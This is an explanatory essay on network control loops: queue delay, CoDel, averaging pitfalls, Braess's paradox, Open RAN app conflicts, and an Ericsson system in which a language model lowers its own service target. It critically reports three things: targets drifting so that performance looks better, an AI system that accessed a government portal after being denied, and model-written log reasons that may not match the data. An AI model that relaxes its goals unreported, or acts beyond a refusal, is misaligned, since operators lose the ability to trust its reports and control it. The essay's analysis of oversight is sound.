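Extra packets in a queue don't make a download any faster. *Controlling Queue Delay* (Nichols and Jacobson, 2012) describes a path that needs 20 packets in transit to stay fully busy. If the sender keeps 25 in transit, the link delivers no more data, and five packets are always waiting. If each packet takes 10 milliseconds to transmit, everything that crosses the link arrives 50 milliseconds later than it needs to.

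Jim Gettys discovered the problem at home, where his children kept complaining that the internet was slow. While he was copying 20 gigabytes of files to MIT, packets took more than 1.2 seconds on a path that normally took less than 10 milliseconds. The transfer ran at the full 2 megabits per second he was paying for, so a speed test would have shown nothing wrong. He had missed the fault earlier because he paused his large transfers whenever he investigated, which emptied the queue.

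Gettys's connection was not unusual. A 2007 study of nearly 2,000 home connections found that when the queue was full, data uploaded over cable generally waited more than a second, and data uploaded over telephone lines often waited more than 600 milliseconds.

Excess buffering also slows the network's control loop, because a sender can't detect a lost packet until the packets ahead of it have drained from the queue. Gettys and Nichols calculate that a link with ten times too much buffer has ten times the delay and takes a hundred times as long to react to congestion.

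### Controlling delay instead of queue length

Active queue management makes a router drop or mark a few packets before its buffer is full, so that senders slow down earlier. This can seem to make the network worse if packet loss is the only metric. The first well-known method, Random Early Detection, dates from 1993 and responds to the average queue length. In 1998 the Internet Research Task Force urged operators to adopt it, but few did, partly because they had little guidance on how to set it up.

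Nichols and Jacobson argue that the length of a queue is the wrong thing to measure. Some queues are useful because they absorb a burst of packets and then empty within about one round trip. Others never empty and only add delay. Both kinds can be the same length at any one moment, so Nichols and Jacobson's method, CoDel (short for "controlled delay"), records how long each packet has waited and looks at the shortest recent wait. This soon falls to nearly zero after a burst but stays high in a queue that never empties.

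If the shortest wait in the queue stays above 5 milliseconds for 100 milliseconds, CoDel drops a packet. It then keeps dropping packets at shorter and shorter intervals until the wait falls below 5 milliseconds. Because CoDel measures time instead of bytes, the same settings work on slow and fast links. Nichols and Jacobson chose the 5-millisecond target by experiment. A lower target sometimes left the link idle, and a higher one hardly increased the amount of data the link carried.

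On a simulated wireless link whose speed kept changing between 1 and 100 megabits per second, delays reached 10 seconds with an ordinary buffer. With CoDel, the delay jumped each time the link slowed but soon came down, and the link carried almost as much data as with the ordinary buffer.

The best field evidence comes from the American cable company Comcast. *Improving Latency with Active Queue Management (AQM) During COVID-19* (Flickinger, Klatsky and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of the same modem from different manufacturers. One used PIE, another method that aims for a target delay. The other had a fixed-size buffer, which Comcast had configured to limit delay to roughly 250 milliseconds. In more than 26,000 tests on busy connections in late 2020, the average delay was 15 to 30 milliseconds in 77 per cent of results for the PIE modem, compared with 1 per cent for the fixed-buffer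 modem. The fixed-buffer modem's average delay was about 250 milliseconds, and its worst delays in some tests exceeded a second.

Comcast had already tuned the fixed buffer, so the experiment comes close to comparing a tuned parameter with a new objective. However, PIE also adds a feedback loop that the fixed buffer lacks, and Meadows ranked feedback loops above parameters too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the loop.

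Comcast has since added a second queue for applications that need quick responses, such as video calls and games, which are supposed to slow down as soon as the network marks their packets. Livingood (2026) reports in *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations* that active queue management had cut the 99th-percentile download delay on busy connections from about 65 milliseconds to 33, and that the second queue cut it to about 18 for the traffic that uses it. Idle connections on the same network have a delay of 13 to 17 milliseconds, so little avoidable delay remains. The second queue was in more than ten million homes by January 2026. T-Mobile and Vodafone have announced work on the same technology, according to press releases cited in *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (2026).

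A mark signals congestion just as a lost packet does, but without losing data, so the network can send marks much more often. On a connection of 1 gigabit per second with a 50-millisecond round trip, an older version of TCP gets a sign of congestion once every 4.75 minutes, while a sender using the new method gets one every 12.5 milliseconds.

### What an average leaves out

Delay is a better metric than packet loss, but an operator still has to combine millions of measurements into one figure a controller can use. Operators usually use an average, which can hide a badly served customer. Suppose nine users in a cell get 22 megabits per second and a tenth, in a farmhouse, gets 2. The average is 20, which is the target of the antenna controller described earlier. If the nine go up to 24 and the farmhouse loses its connection, the average rises to 21.6.

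Averages over time have the same weakness. A video call that freezes for two seconds every minute may have an excellent average speed. Ray, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* that speed tests have been known to discard extreme readings, which often correspond to the glitches people notice on calls.

Changing how measurements are summarised can greatly change how a controller treats users. Suppose ten users share one cell's transmission time. Nine are near the cell, and each would get 100 megabits per second if the cell transmitted only to that user. The tenth is distant and would get only 5. With equal shares of the time, each near user gets 10 megabits per second, the distant user gets 0.5, and the average is 9.05. The table shows what happens if a controller optimises the shares instead, assuming it treats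 the near users equally.

| Instruction to the controller | Each near user | Distant user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average speed | 11.1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Maximise the speed that nine in ten users reach | 11.1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Maximise the slowest user's speed | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Maximise the average, with at least 1 megabit for everyone | 8.9 | 1.0 | 8.1 |

The second instruction is a percentile. Percentiles reveal poor service that an average would hide, which is why Livingood reports the 99th percentile for delay. As an objective, however, a percentile doesn't reward a controller for improving service to anyone beyond the cut-off, and here the distant user does as badly as under the average. The effect also depends on what the percentile counts. If an operator tracks the 99th-percentile delay over all packets and a farmhouse sends one packet in 200, every packet from the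 farmhouse could be late while the figure stays within its limit. Extreme percentiles can also fluctuate because they depend on very little data. Only ten packets in a thousand are slower than the 99th percentile.

The third instruction protects the distant user by giving them 69 per cent of the cell's time, which leaves the near users with about a third of the speed they had with equal shares. If the distant user walks into a basement where the cell could send them at most 1 megabit per second, all ten users drop to 0.9 megabits per second.

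An explicit constraint, as in the last row, takes much less from the other users. It would also fix the energy example, because a controller that must deliver at least 10 bits to the distant users can't improve its score by dropping them and has to save energy some other way. But users who are guaranteed a minimum can easily end up with only that minimum. The distant user in the table gets exactly 1 megabit, and the controller won't provide more while the near users can use the time more efficiently. In the basement, no division of the cell's time gives all ten users 1 megabit, so the controller also needs a rule for when it can't meet the constraint.

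A constraint can also be a poor stand-in for the goal. A controller can satisfy "at least 1 megabit for every connected user" by disconnecting a distant user. To prevent this, the operator would have to write the constraint to cover every customer in the area, connected or not, and would need a way to count them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several metrics, so that errors in one partly cancel errors in another. They propose this as future research and haven't tested it. Combining metrics should work best when they have different flaws. Average speed, total data carried and energy per bit can all improve when a cell drops a distant user, so combining them would not protect that user.

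### Which failures tuning can repair

Better tuning can't fix a wrong metric and would only bring the controller to the same result sooner. The energy controller counts joules and bits correctly and finds the lowest available ratio of joules to bits. Ericsson's packet controller was also working as designed when a weight near 1 led to errors in about 60 per cent of blocks.

Sometimes the metric is right but the measurement of it is wrong. Ray and colleagues connected two computers through a router and ran speed tests with several kinds of queue management. With the link limited to 800 megabits per second, the tests measured less than 700. When the researchers allowed the router to send short bursts above the limit, the results came close to 800. Similarly, a shorter measuring interval might reveal the freezes in a video call.

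Changing a setting won't fix other measurement problems. In the same experiments, one type of queue management shared the link fairly between the speed test and a competing download. The test then measured only its own share, which is a poor guide to the link's capacity. At a limit of 900 megabits per second, the standard deviation of the results was 1.5 megabits per second without the competing download or the burst allowance, and 138 with both. Tuning also can't recover data that nobody collects. If an operator calculates average speed from connected phones, a customer who loses service disappears from the average instead of lowering it.

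Tuning helps most when the metric and the measurement are both sound but the optimiser is weak. For example, lowering the gain fixes the sender whose rate never settled at a gain of 6. But a controller stuck at a poor local maximum may need a different search method.

An operator can often tell whether the measurement, the metric or the optimiser is at fault by measuring the same quantity independently. If the result disagrees with the controller's figure, the controller's measurement is at fault. If the two agree and the score is good but customers still complain, the metric is probably at fault. If the score is poor and engineers know of settings that would do better, the optimiser is weak.

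A network can have more than one of these faults, and a weak optimiser may hide a bad metric. An energy controller that makes only small changes to its transmit power might never try dropping the distant users. If engineers then improve its search, the controller may find that option and make service worse.

Engineers can also spend years tuning a system with the wrong metric. As the problems with Random Early Detection became clear, researchers proposed new versions, often with more settings. Nichols and Jacobson began studying in 1998 why the original was so hard to configure, and they produced a version that needed only one parameter. Almost any method worked for long downloads, but almost none worked for bursts of traffic. CoDel still drops packets early to slow senders down, but it bases that decision on the shortest recent wait instead of the average queue length.

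## What happens when several controllers pursue different goals?

A controller with a good metric and a strong optimiser can still make a network worse, because other controllers are changing the same network at the same time. A mobile operator might run one program to save energy, another to balance load and a third to extend coverage, each from a different supplier. Yaqoob and colleagues adopt the advice from systems thinking to optimise the relationships among a system's parts instead of each part separately. Braess's paradox, which they mention only briefly, shows why this advice matters even when every part has the same goal.

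### Braess's paradox

Suppose one unit of traffic has to cross a network by either of two routes. Each route has a narrow link and a wide link. The upper route starts with its narrow link, and the lower route starts with its wide one. The delay on a narrow link equals the amount of traffic on it, while the delay on a wide link is always 1. Traffic splits evenly between the routes, so each narrow link has a delay of 0.5 and the total delay on either route is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

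An engineer then adds a link with no delay from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one. A packet can now use both narrow links and avoid both wide ones. The first packets to do this take only 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, so others follow. Once all the traffic has switched, each narrow link has a delay of 1 and every packet takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No packet gains by going back, because each of the old routes now also takes 1 + 1 = 2.

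In *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2002) use this example to study users who each pick their own fastest path. They credit another researcher with observing that the same thing happens when a routing protocol picks the paths, if it sends each packet along the one with the least delay. An operator's own routers could therefore cause the problem without any selfish users.

Now suppose a single controller minimises total delay instead. Let p be the fraction of traffic on the new link, with the rest split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow link carries (1 + p)/2 and the wide links carry 1 − p between them, so

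total delay = 2 × ((1 + p)/2)² + (1 − p) = 1.5 + p²/2

This is smallest when p is 0. The controller leaves the new link empty and everyone keeps a delay of 1.5.

Separate routers can reach the same result if each one counts the delay that its packets cause for others. On a narrow link, extra traffic has a delay of x and adds another x to the delay of traffic already there, so the router counts 2x. With an even split, the total is then 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for the path over the new link and 1 + 1 = 2 for the old routes, so no router can lower its total by switching. This works like the link prices described earlier. Making the original routers react faster would only bring the delay of 2 sooner.

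Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish routing produces at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total delay when delay rises in a straight line with traffic, as it does here. The example reaches that limit, since 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4/3. If delay can rise more steeply, there is no such limit.

The harm also depends on how busy the network is. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), a translation of Braess's 1968 German paper, includes the original example, in which a new road raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92 when six units of traffic use the network. Under the same formulas, the road cuts travel time from 61 to 52 with two units of traffic, and nobody uses it with 20. An engineer who tested a new link only in light traffic could therefore wrongly conclude that it also helps when the network is busier.

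Braess writes in *A Paradox on Traffic Networks* that the effect is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, because an equilibrium and an optimum are different things. The optimum also depends on how traffic patterns are judged. Braess used the longest journey, noted that the average would give similar results, and left the choice of measure to traffic planners because mathematics can't settle it.

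### An energy saver and a load balancer

Controllers with different goals can interfere with each other more directly. Open RAN is a set of specifications that lets a mobile operator combine radio equipment and software from different suppliers. In an Open RAN network, separate control programs run on a shared platform. Programs called xApps act within 10 milliseconds to a second, and others called rApps act more slowly.

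Suppose neighbouring cells A and B have the same capacity, and the area's total traffic equals 90 per cent of one cell's capacity. A load balancer shifts load from the busier cell to the quieter one, 10 percentage points at a time. When B's load is below 30 per cent, an energy saver moves B's users to A and switches B off. It switches B back on if A's load goes above 85 per cent.

| Step | Action | Load on A | Load on B |
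|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both cells are on | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | The load balancer shifts 10 points to B | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | B is below 30%, so the energy saver empties it and switches it off | 90% | Off |
| 3 | A is above 85%, so the energy saver switches B on | 90% | 0% |
| 4 | The load balancer shifts 10 points to B | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | B is below 30%, so the energy saver empties it and switches it off | 90% | Off |

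Steps 3 to 5 then repeat. Both programs follow their rules, but phones keep moving to B and back, and the operator gets neither a balanced load nor the full energy saving.

Tuning can stop the cycle. If the load balancer shifts 35 points at once, B's load goes to 35 per cent and B stays on. If the energy saver waits until A reaches 95 per cent before switching B on, B stays off and A carries everything. Because these two fixes leave the network in different states, the step size and the threshold both count as part of an objective by the test given earlier. An engineer who changes either one just to stop the cycle also decides whether the operator pays to run a second cell or its customers have to use a crowded one.

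*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a similar case in which the energy saver only lowers the power of neighbouring cells. The load balancer still sends users to those cells, and many users get a poor signal or lose their connection during the move.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, divides conflicts between apps into three types.

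In a direct conflict, two apps try to set the same parameter. For example, a coverage app might try to raise an antenna's power while an energy app tries to lower it. Software can detect this by comparing the requests before either change takes effect.

In an indirect conflict, two apps set different parameters that affect the same metric. For example, if a coverage app tilts an antenna, more calls may drop, and the app meant to prevent dropped calls doesn't control the tilt. Software can look for such conflicts if engineers have recorded which parameters affect which metrics.

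An implicit conflict comes from a connection that nobody has recorded. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) treats it as an indirect conflict that engineers discover only when the network is running. Once they record the connection, it becomes an ordinary indirect conflict.

Researchers don't agree on these definitions. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) and *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) call a conflict implicit if the apps pursue different metrics through different parameters. By that definition, the conflict over cell B is implicit even after engineers understand it. Two detection systems could therefore report different numbers of implicit conflicts in the same network.

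Keeping complete records is hard because a modern cell can have more than 2,000 adjustable parameters. Wadud and colleagues estimate that just 20 apps sharing five parameters create about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval.

### How much damage conflicts do

In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) ran a throughput app and an energy app together. Throughput fell to about half its level with the throughput app alone, and the network used more radio resources than with the energy app alone, so neither app met its goal. Even two apps with similar goals reduced throughput by about 16 per cent. However, these apps were simple stand-ins. Every quarter of a second, each picked a new allocation at random around a fixed average. Commercial apps that respond to demand might clash less often.

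A small conflict between controllers can make a network unstable. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested two apps with real radio signals and three Samsung phones. The apps divided one cell's capacity between two slices, portions set aside for different groups of users. One app always gave each slice half. The other gave the priority slice the average of 50% and the percentage of phones in that slice.

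With one phone on each slice, both apps chose 50 per cent. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the second app's choice rose to

(2/3 + 1/2) ÷ 2 = 58 per cent

Both apps sent instructions every ten seconds, and download speeds began to swing. In one run, a phone's speed repeatedly more than doubled and then fell back. When the researchers added a rule that always rejected the equal-split app's requests, the average standard deviation of download speed fell 78 per cent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. The evidence that the rule raised average speed is much weaker. The average rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but individual runs ranged from 10.7 to 17.6, so the gain could be chance.

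### Four remedies and who ranks the goals

The conflict over cell B shows how the main remedies differ.

| Remedy | What happens to cell B | Who ranks the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | One app always overrules the other | The operator ranks the apps |
| Shared objective | One program controls both load and power, using a single formula | The operator ranks the goals when writing the formula |
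| Negotiation | The apps share their plans or settle on a compromise | Whoever chose the bargaining rule and its weights |
| Central arbiter | Separate software approves, delays or changes each request | The operator chooses which metrics to protect |

Priorities are the simplest to set up, but the lower-ranked goal is ignored whenever the apps conflict. To reduce this problem, Brach del Prever and colleagues also let the operator set a tolerance for conflict between 0 and 1. Before installing an app, their software predicts its conflict with higher-ranked apps and leaves it out if that conflict exceeds the tolerance. In their tests, a tolerance of 0.25 allowed the pair that lost 16 per cent of throughput and excluded one that lost about 32 per cent. Leaving an app out can be wasteful, though, because a throughput app and an energy app may both use few resources when few people are online.

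Apps that share an objective do not conflict. A single program could minimise energy use while keeping each cell's load at or below 85 per cent. It would keep B on and send it at least 5 points of load. If the operator raised the limit to 95 per cent, the program would switch B off and leave it off. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* (2025) describes a similar controller that balances load and switches off cells that contribute little. The paper reports an energy saving of 72 per cent compared with leaving every cell on. A comparison with separate energy and load-balancing apps would better show the value of combining them.

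Shared objectives become harder to use as the network grows. Brach del Prever and colleagues think it is impractical to control a whole network with a single algorithm, because it would have to search too many combinations of settings in real time. They prefer separate apps that each control part of the network.

Negotiation can be as simple as a warning. In *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (2024), the energy saver issues a "FORBID" policy for any cell it plans to switch off, and the traffic-steering app moves users elsewhere first. This would stop the load balancer from sending phones to B just before B shuts down. But the energy saver has already decided to switch B off, so energy saving implicitly takes priority.

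Bargaining gives both apps some influence. One method in Wadud and colleagues' 2024 paper, the Nash social welfare function, picks the setting with the highest product of the apps' scores. Suppose low power scores 3 for coverage and 9 for energy, medium power scores 5 and 6, and high power scores 9 and 2. The products are 27, 30 and 18, so the method picks medium power.

Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so this is alpha-fairness with an alpha of 1 and apps in place of users. It gives every app equal weight, which may not be what the operator wants. If the operator installs a second energy app with the same scores, the products become 243, 180 and 36, and low power wins, even though the operator's priorities haven't changed. A weighted version can correct this, but someone has to choose the weights.

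Apps can also learn to cooperate by training together. Brach del Prever and colleagues object that suppliers usually train their apps separately, so this may not be possible in an Open RAN network.

### Testing an arbiter

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, November 2026) reports the most detailed recent comparison, a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 devices. A coverage app and an energy app send requests to change transmit power in opposite directions. The operator sets a minimum signal strength of −95 dBm (values closer to zero mean a stronger signal).

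For each conflict, the arbiter predicts the weakest signal in the cell after the requested changes. Its predictions are usually within 3.36 decibels of the true value. If the predicted signal is above the minimum by more than that margin, the arbiter allows both requests. If it is below the minimum by more than that margin, the arbiter keeps the coverage app's request and allows only as much of the power cut as it can without the signal falling below the minimum, which may be none. If the prediction is within the margin, the arbiter holds back the power cut and waits up to a second for new measurements.

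| Policy | Throughput (megabits per second) | Energy (joules) | Signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage app always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Arbiter | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The arbiter did best on all three measures, but the weakest signal was still too low at more than half of the decisions, and it used only 2.6 per cent less energy than no intervention. Always siding with the coverage app left signals weak more often than the arbiter did, which is surprising because the arbiter sometimes allows power to be reduced. Wadud and colleagues credit the arbiter's selective interventions, but this doesn't explain the difference.

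The arbiter also reportedly made 30 per cent fewer interventions than the priority rule. In the run examined, it modified 280 of 400 conflicts, delayed 101 and let 19 through unchanged. If delays count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5 per cent.

The operator, not the arbiter, ranks the goals. Here the operator chose to protect signal strength, so the energy app can cut power only as far as that protection allows. If the operator protected a limit on energy use instead, the same method could reject requests from the coverage app.

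Intervening also has costs, and some conflicts end on their own. The same team's *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a method that weighs the expected benefit of each intervention against its cost. In simulations with four apps, the method delayed action on 66.8 per cent of conflicts, intervened in 19.8 per cent and tolerated the rest. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. That ratio favours a selective method, because skipping conflicts where intervening brings less benefit raises the average even if the total benefit falls.

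### Separate organisations and the tussle argument

All four remedies need someone with the authority to impose them. An operator can rank the apps in its own network, but not another company's goals. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) argues that the internet's users, companies and governments may have opposing interests, and that each tries to shape the network in its own favour. The paper calls this struggle a tussle.

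Some conflicts between organisations resemble Braess's paradox, because everyone could do better. Suppose two operators exchange traffic and each can hand packets over at a near or a far exchange point. Using the near point puts 1 unit of load on the sender's network and 4 on the receiver's, while using the far point puts 3 on the sender's and 1 on the receiver's. Each operator reduces its own load by 2 units by choosing the near point, whatever the other does. If both do so, each carries 1 unit for its own traffic and 4 for the other's, a total of 5, whereas each would carry only 4 if both used the far point.

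These operators don't need a shared objective. Each can sign a contract to use the far exchange purely because it would save money, as long as it can check that the other keeps the agreement. The contract moves them from a point that is worse for both to a point on the Pareto front described earlier.

A conflict is harder to resolve when the parties are already on the Pareto front. If an internet provider wants to slow down video at busy times and a video company wants full quality, any change that helps one may hurt the other. A shared formula would need a weight for each company's interests, and neither has to accept the other's choice of weights. A regulator could impose a formula, but the companies would then try to influence the regulator.

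The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, takes Clark's work as evidence that engineers cannot remove the internet's social conflicts by building values into it. Designers can give some parties an advantage, but the conflicts will reappear elsewhere.

Self-driving networks could also conflict with each other, as the two apps did over cell B. If one operator's software moves traffic away from a busy link and into a neighbouring network, the neighbour's software may send it back. Neither operator can see all of the other's measurements or overrule the other's controller. They might still agree on a parameter, such as how often each may reroute traffic, even if they could never agree on a goal.

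## Should the network be allowed to relax its own goals?

Ranking the goals helps when two of them conflict, but it doesn't help when a goal can't be met under any setting. A phone may be too far from the antenna to receive the speed its owner pays for. The controller can keep missing that target, or the target can be lowered. In a simulation by Demirel and colleagues at Ericsson, a language model lowered the target, and the cell as a whole carried more data.

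### A target of 7 megabits, "whenever possible"

The experiment used Ericsson's full system of interpreter, optimiser and controller. The operator instructed it to maximise cell throughput and give streaming users an average of at least 7 megabits per second "whenever possible". Users who are moving fast or at the edge of a cell often can't get that much. The researchers compared a version that kept this target fixed with one that could lower it. Once the second version began lowering its target, halfway through the simulation, cell throughput rose by 4.79 per cent.

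The system first calculates the share of recent readings that are below the service's target, and it starts an alert when that share exceeds a set level. The alert ends only when the share drops below a second, lower level, which stops it from switching on and off repeatedly.

During an alert, a small language model reads a summary of the readings and recommends raising the target, lowering it or leaving it alone. The model has to justify its choice with figures from the summary, but it never chooses the size of the change. Conventional code calculates a reduction as

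reduction = gain × (target − average reading − deadband)

The deadband is a small shortfall that the code ignores. The code also limits the size of each change, how often it makes changes, and the changes it can make during one alert. It never lowers the target below a fixed floor.

In the paper's worked example, 60 per cent of readings were below 7 megabits, with an average of 6.92 and a low of 3.08. About 14 per cent of data blocks had errors, compared with a desired 10 per cent. The model recommended lowering the target, and the code lowered it to 6.92. A log recorded the old and new targets, the time and the reason.

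### Where the extra throughput came from

According to Demirel and colleagues, a rigid target makes the system spend radio resources on users who will miss it anyway. Lowering the target frees those resources for users with better signals, who can receive more data. Some of the gain may also come from users with poor signals losing fewer packets. The high error rate in the example suggests that the controller was packing data too densely to reach 7 megabits, and a lower target lets it pack more cautiously. The 4.79 per cent figure covers the whole cell, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came at the expense of users with poor signals.

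Some increase in throughput was also likely whether or not lowering the target was a good idea. Reducing a minimum keeps every earlier solution available and adds new ones, so the best achievable throughput can only rise or stay the same. The earlier example of ten users sharing a cell's time shows how far this can go. Nine of them could each get 100 megabits per second with the cell to themselves, and the distant one could get 5. If the controller guarantees the distant user a minimum of m megabits, then

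average speed = 10 − 1.9m

A minimum of 1 megabit gives an average cell throughput of 8.1, a minimum of 0.9 gives 8.29, and no minimum gives 10. Every reduction in the minimum raises the average, including the one that ends the distant user's service. An operator that judged reductions only by cell throughput would therefore never reject one as too large.

Ericsson's system was allowed to lower the target because the instruction included the words "whenever possible". Its templates can also mark which constraints the software may change. In the worked example, the minimum speed has this mark, but the limits on errors and delay don't. The permission is less clear for the paper's earlier goal of 99.99 per cent reliability for critical traffic, which was a guarantee with no such qualification. Demirel and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the interpreter could relax that target too if the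 signal stayed poor. An operator that had sold the guarantee to a hospital would presumably want to know before the target was relaxed.

### Eroding goals

Yaqoob and colleagues list "eroding goals" among the traps that systems thinkers see repeatedly. People who miss a target lower it instead of fixing the cause, then miss the new target and lower that as well. The usual illustration is the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. The trap is a special case of "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a symptom and makes people less motivated to find a lasting solution.

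When a farmhouse has a weak signal from a mobile network, the lasting solution might be another antenna. Repeated alerts would help an engineer justify the cost, but the alerts stop if the network lowers its target.

Ericsson's published algorithm is vulnerable to this because it measures each shortfall against the current target, not the original one. In the worked example, the new target was the same as the average speed the system had just measured. With a gain of 1 and no deadband, and if the other limits don't intervene, every reduction follows the rule

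new target = the lower of the old target and the latest average

Suppose the average speed falls over several months as traffic grows, and each fall leads to one reduction.

| Month | Average speed | Current target | Shortfall from current target | Shortfall from 7 megabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.92 | 7.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 6.92 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 6.65 | 6.80 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
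| 4 | 6.50 | 6.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 6.30 | 6.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 6.30 | 6.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

By the sixth month, the average speed is 10 per cent below what the operator asked for, but it meets the current target exactly.

The target can fall even if the service isn't getting worse. If the average fluctuates between 6.6 and 7.2 megabits with no trend, bad periods lower the target and good ones don't restore it, so it ends up near 6.6. The language model can recommend an increase, but the algorithm consults it only during an alert, when the service is often missing its target. Once the alert ends, no step in the algorithm returns the target to 7.

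Most of the limits only slow this process. The maximum change and the waiting time affect how quickly the target falls, much as a gain does, but not how far. The allowance of changes resets with each alert, but the paper also mentions a lifetime budget, which would eventually stop the decline. Without that budget, the floor determines how low the target can go. By the test given earlier, the floor is therefore part of the objective, and an operator should choose it as carefully as the original target.

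Lowering a target can also make the system look more successful. Demirel and colleagues propose judging it partly by how much it reduces the share of readings that miss the target. Suppose six readings in ten are below 7 megabits, and two of those six are between 6.92 and 7. Lowering the target to 6.92 cuts the share that miss it from 60 to 40 per cent without making anyone's connection faster.

### How to tell a justified revision from drift

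In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows advised people to keep their standards fixed however poor recent performance has been. A network can work towards a lower target for a while and still be consistent with this advice, as long as it keeps the original target on record and reports every shortfall from it. This would be a small change to Ericsson's system, because the log already stores the old target whenever the software changes it. The monitor would only need to compare the readings with the original target as well as the current one.

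These reports would reveal drift, but they wouldn't show whether a particular reduction was justified. It is reasonable to require that the operator agreed in advance that the network could lower this target, that the network could not have met it, and that the target goes back up when conditions improve. A reduction that fails any of these requirements is drift, even if the log contains a good explanation for it.

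Ericsson's experiment passes the first part because of its wording. The second part is harder to check, since the language model receives only a summary of speeds and errors. The summary shows that the service missed its target but not whether the target was achievable. The figures could be the same whether a cell serves a distant user poorly or can't reach them.

Whether a goal counts as "possible" can also depend on how much service other users may lose. In the ten-user cell, giving the distant user 1 megabit takes a fifth of the cell's time, in which the near users could have received 20 megabits, so it reduces total speed by 19 megabits. If that user is in the basement from the same example, the same service is still physically possible, but it takes all of the cell's time, reduces total speed by 99 megabits and leaves the other nine users with nothing.

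An operator can say how much a promise is worth by replacing the strict minimum with a penalty:

maximise total speed − penalty × shortfall from 1 megabit

With a penalty of 50 per megabit, the controller provides the full megabit when doing so costs 19 and stops when the cost is 99. Service resumes when the user leaves the basement, because the target never changed. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and the operator might add a smaller guaranteed minimum so that people in basements get some service.

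### Who should approve a lower target?

The strongest reason to let software lower a target is speed. Radio signals can fade within seconds, while a person may need minutes to study a request. If 1,000 cells each sent one request an hour, a new request would arrive every 3.6 seconds on average. Anyone answering them all would probably start approving them without reading them.

Keeping an impossible target while waiting for an answer also has a drawback. Ericsson's optimiser counts a trial as a success only if it meets every constraint, so one impossible constraint makes every trial fail. The search area then keeps shrinking until the optimiser starts again elsewhere.

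The main reason to require human approval is that the software may have no record of why a target exists. A speed of 7 megabits per second might be a contractual promise or just a rough figure that an engineer chose, and both would look the same in a template. Lowering the target could be harmless, or it could breach the contract.

Yaqoob and colleagues expect people to remain involved in network management. Algorithms can prevent many trivial manual mistakes but also make blunders, and human intuition is sometimes excellent and sometimes flawed. They want the networking community to work out which decisions it can safely leave to algorithms and which need human oversight, and they suggest oversight for policies that involve ethics and human subjects. A rule that takes capacity from some users to serve others seems to be one such policy. They also doubt whether operators should make ethical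 decisions for users at all, but leave the question open.

Human approval alone would not prevent drift. The eroding-goals pattern comes from studies of human organisations, and a manager whose bonus depends on meeting targets has a personal reason to approve lower ones. Reports of shortfalls from the original target are therefore needed whether a person or a program approves the changes.

As a practical compromise, people could approve a range instead of each change. Before the system goes live, the operator would decide which targets can move, how far and for how long. Software could then lower a target during a fade and restore it afterwards without further approval. It would need new approval to go below the floor or to keep a target below its original value for more than, say, a month. Under this rule, a manager would learn of the decline in the table early in the second month, when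 the average was still close to 7 megabits.

Philippe Ensarguet, a vice president at the operator Orange, describes a similar approach to autonomy in general, in which software progresses from assisting people to recommending actions, then to acting within defined boundaries, and eventually to coordinating work across domains. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) reports that Ensarguet thinks operators must earn trust and prove business value at each step instead of treating autonomy as the objective. If software could change its own goals, the boundaries would have to cover targets as well as actions, because it could respect every limit on power and routing while setting targets for slower and slower service.

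Boundaries are useful only if an operator can tell whether software has stayed within them. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give AI agents without proof of what the agents did and why. In one recent incident that raises this concern, an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request. Ericsson's log provides some of the proof by recording each change and when it happened. The reasons in the log are less reliable because a language model writes them, and Demirel and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons may not match the numbers.

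### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can monitor them, override their decisions and stop them. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision in advance, so even a high-risk system could lower a target by itself if someone was able to step in.

These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk category includes safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, and the rules for them were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The rules will now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that October, only one of the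 standards had appeared. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the postponement doesn't change the human-oversight duties themselves.

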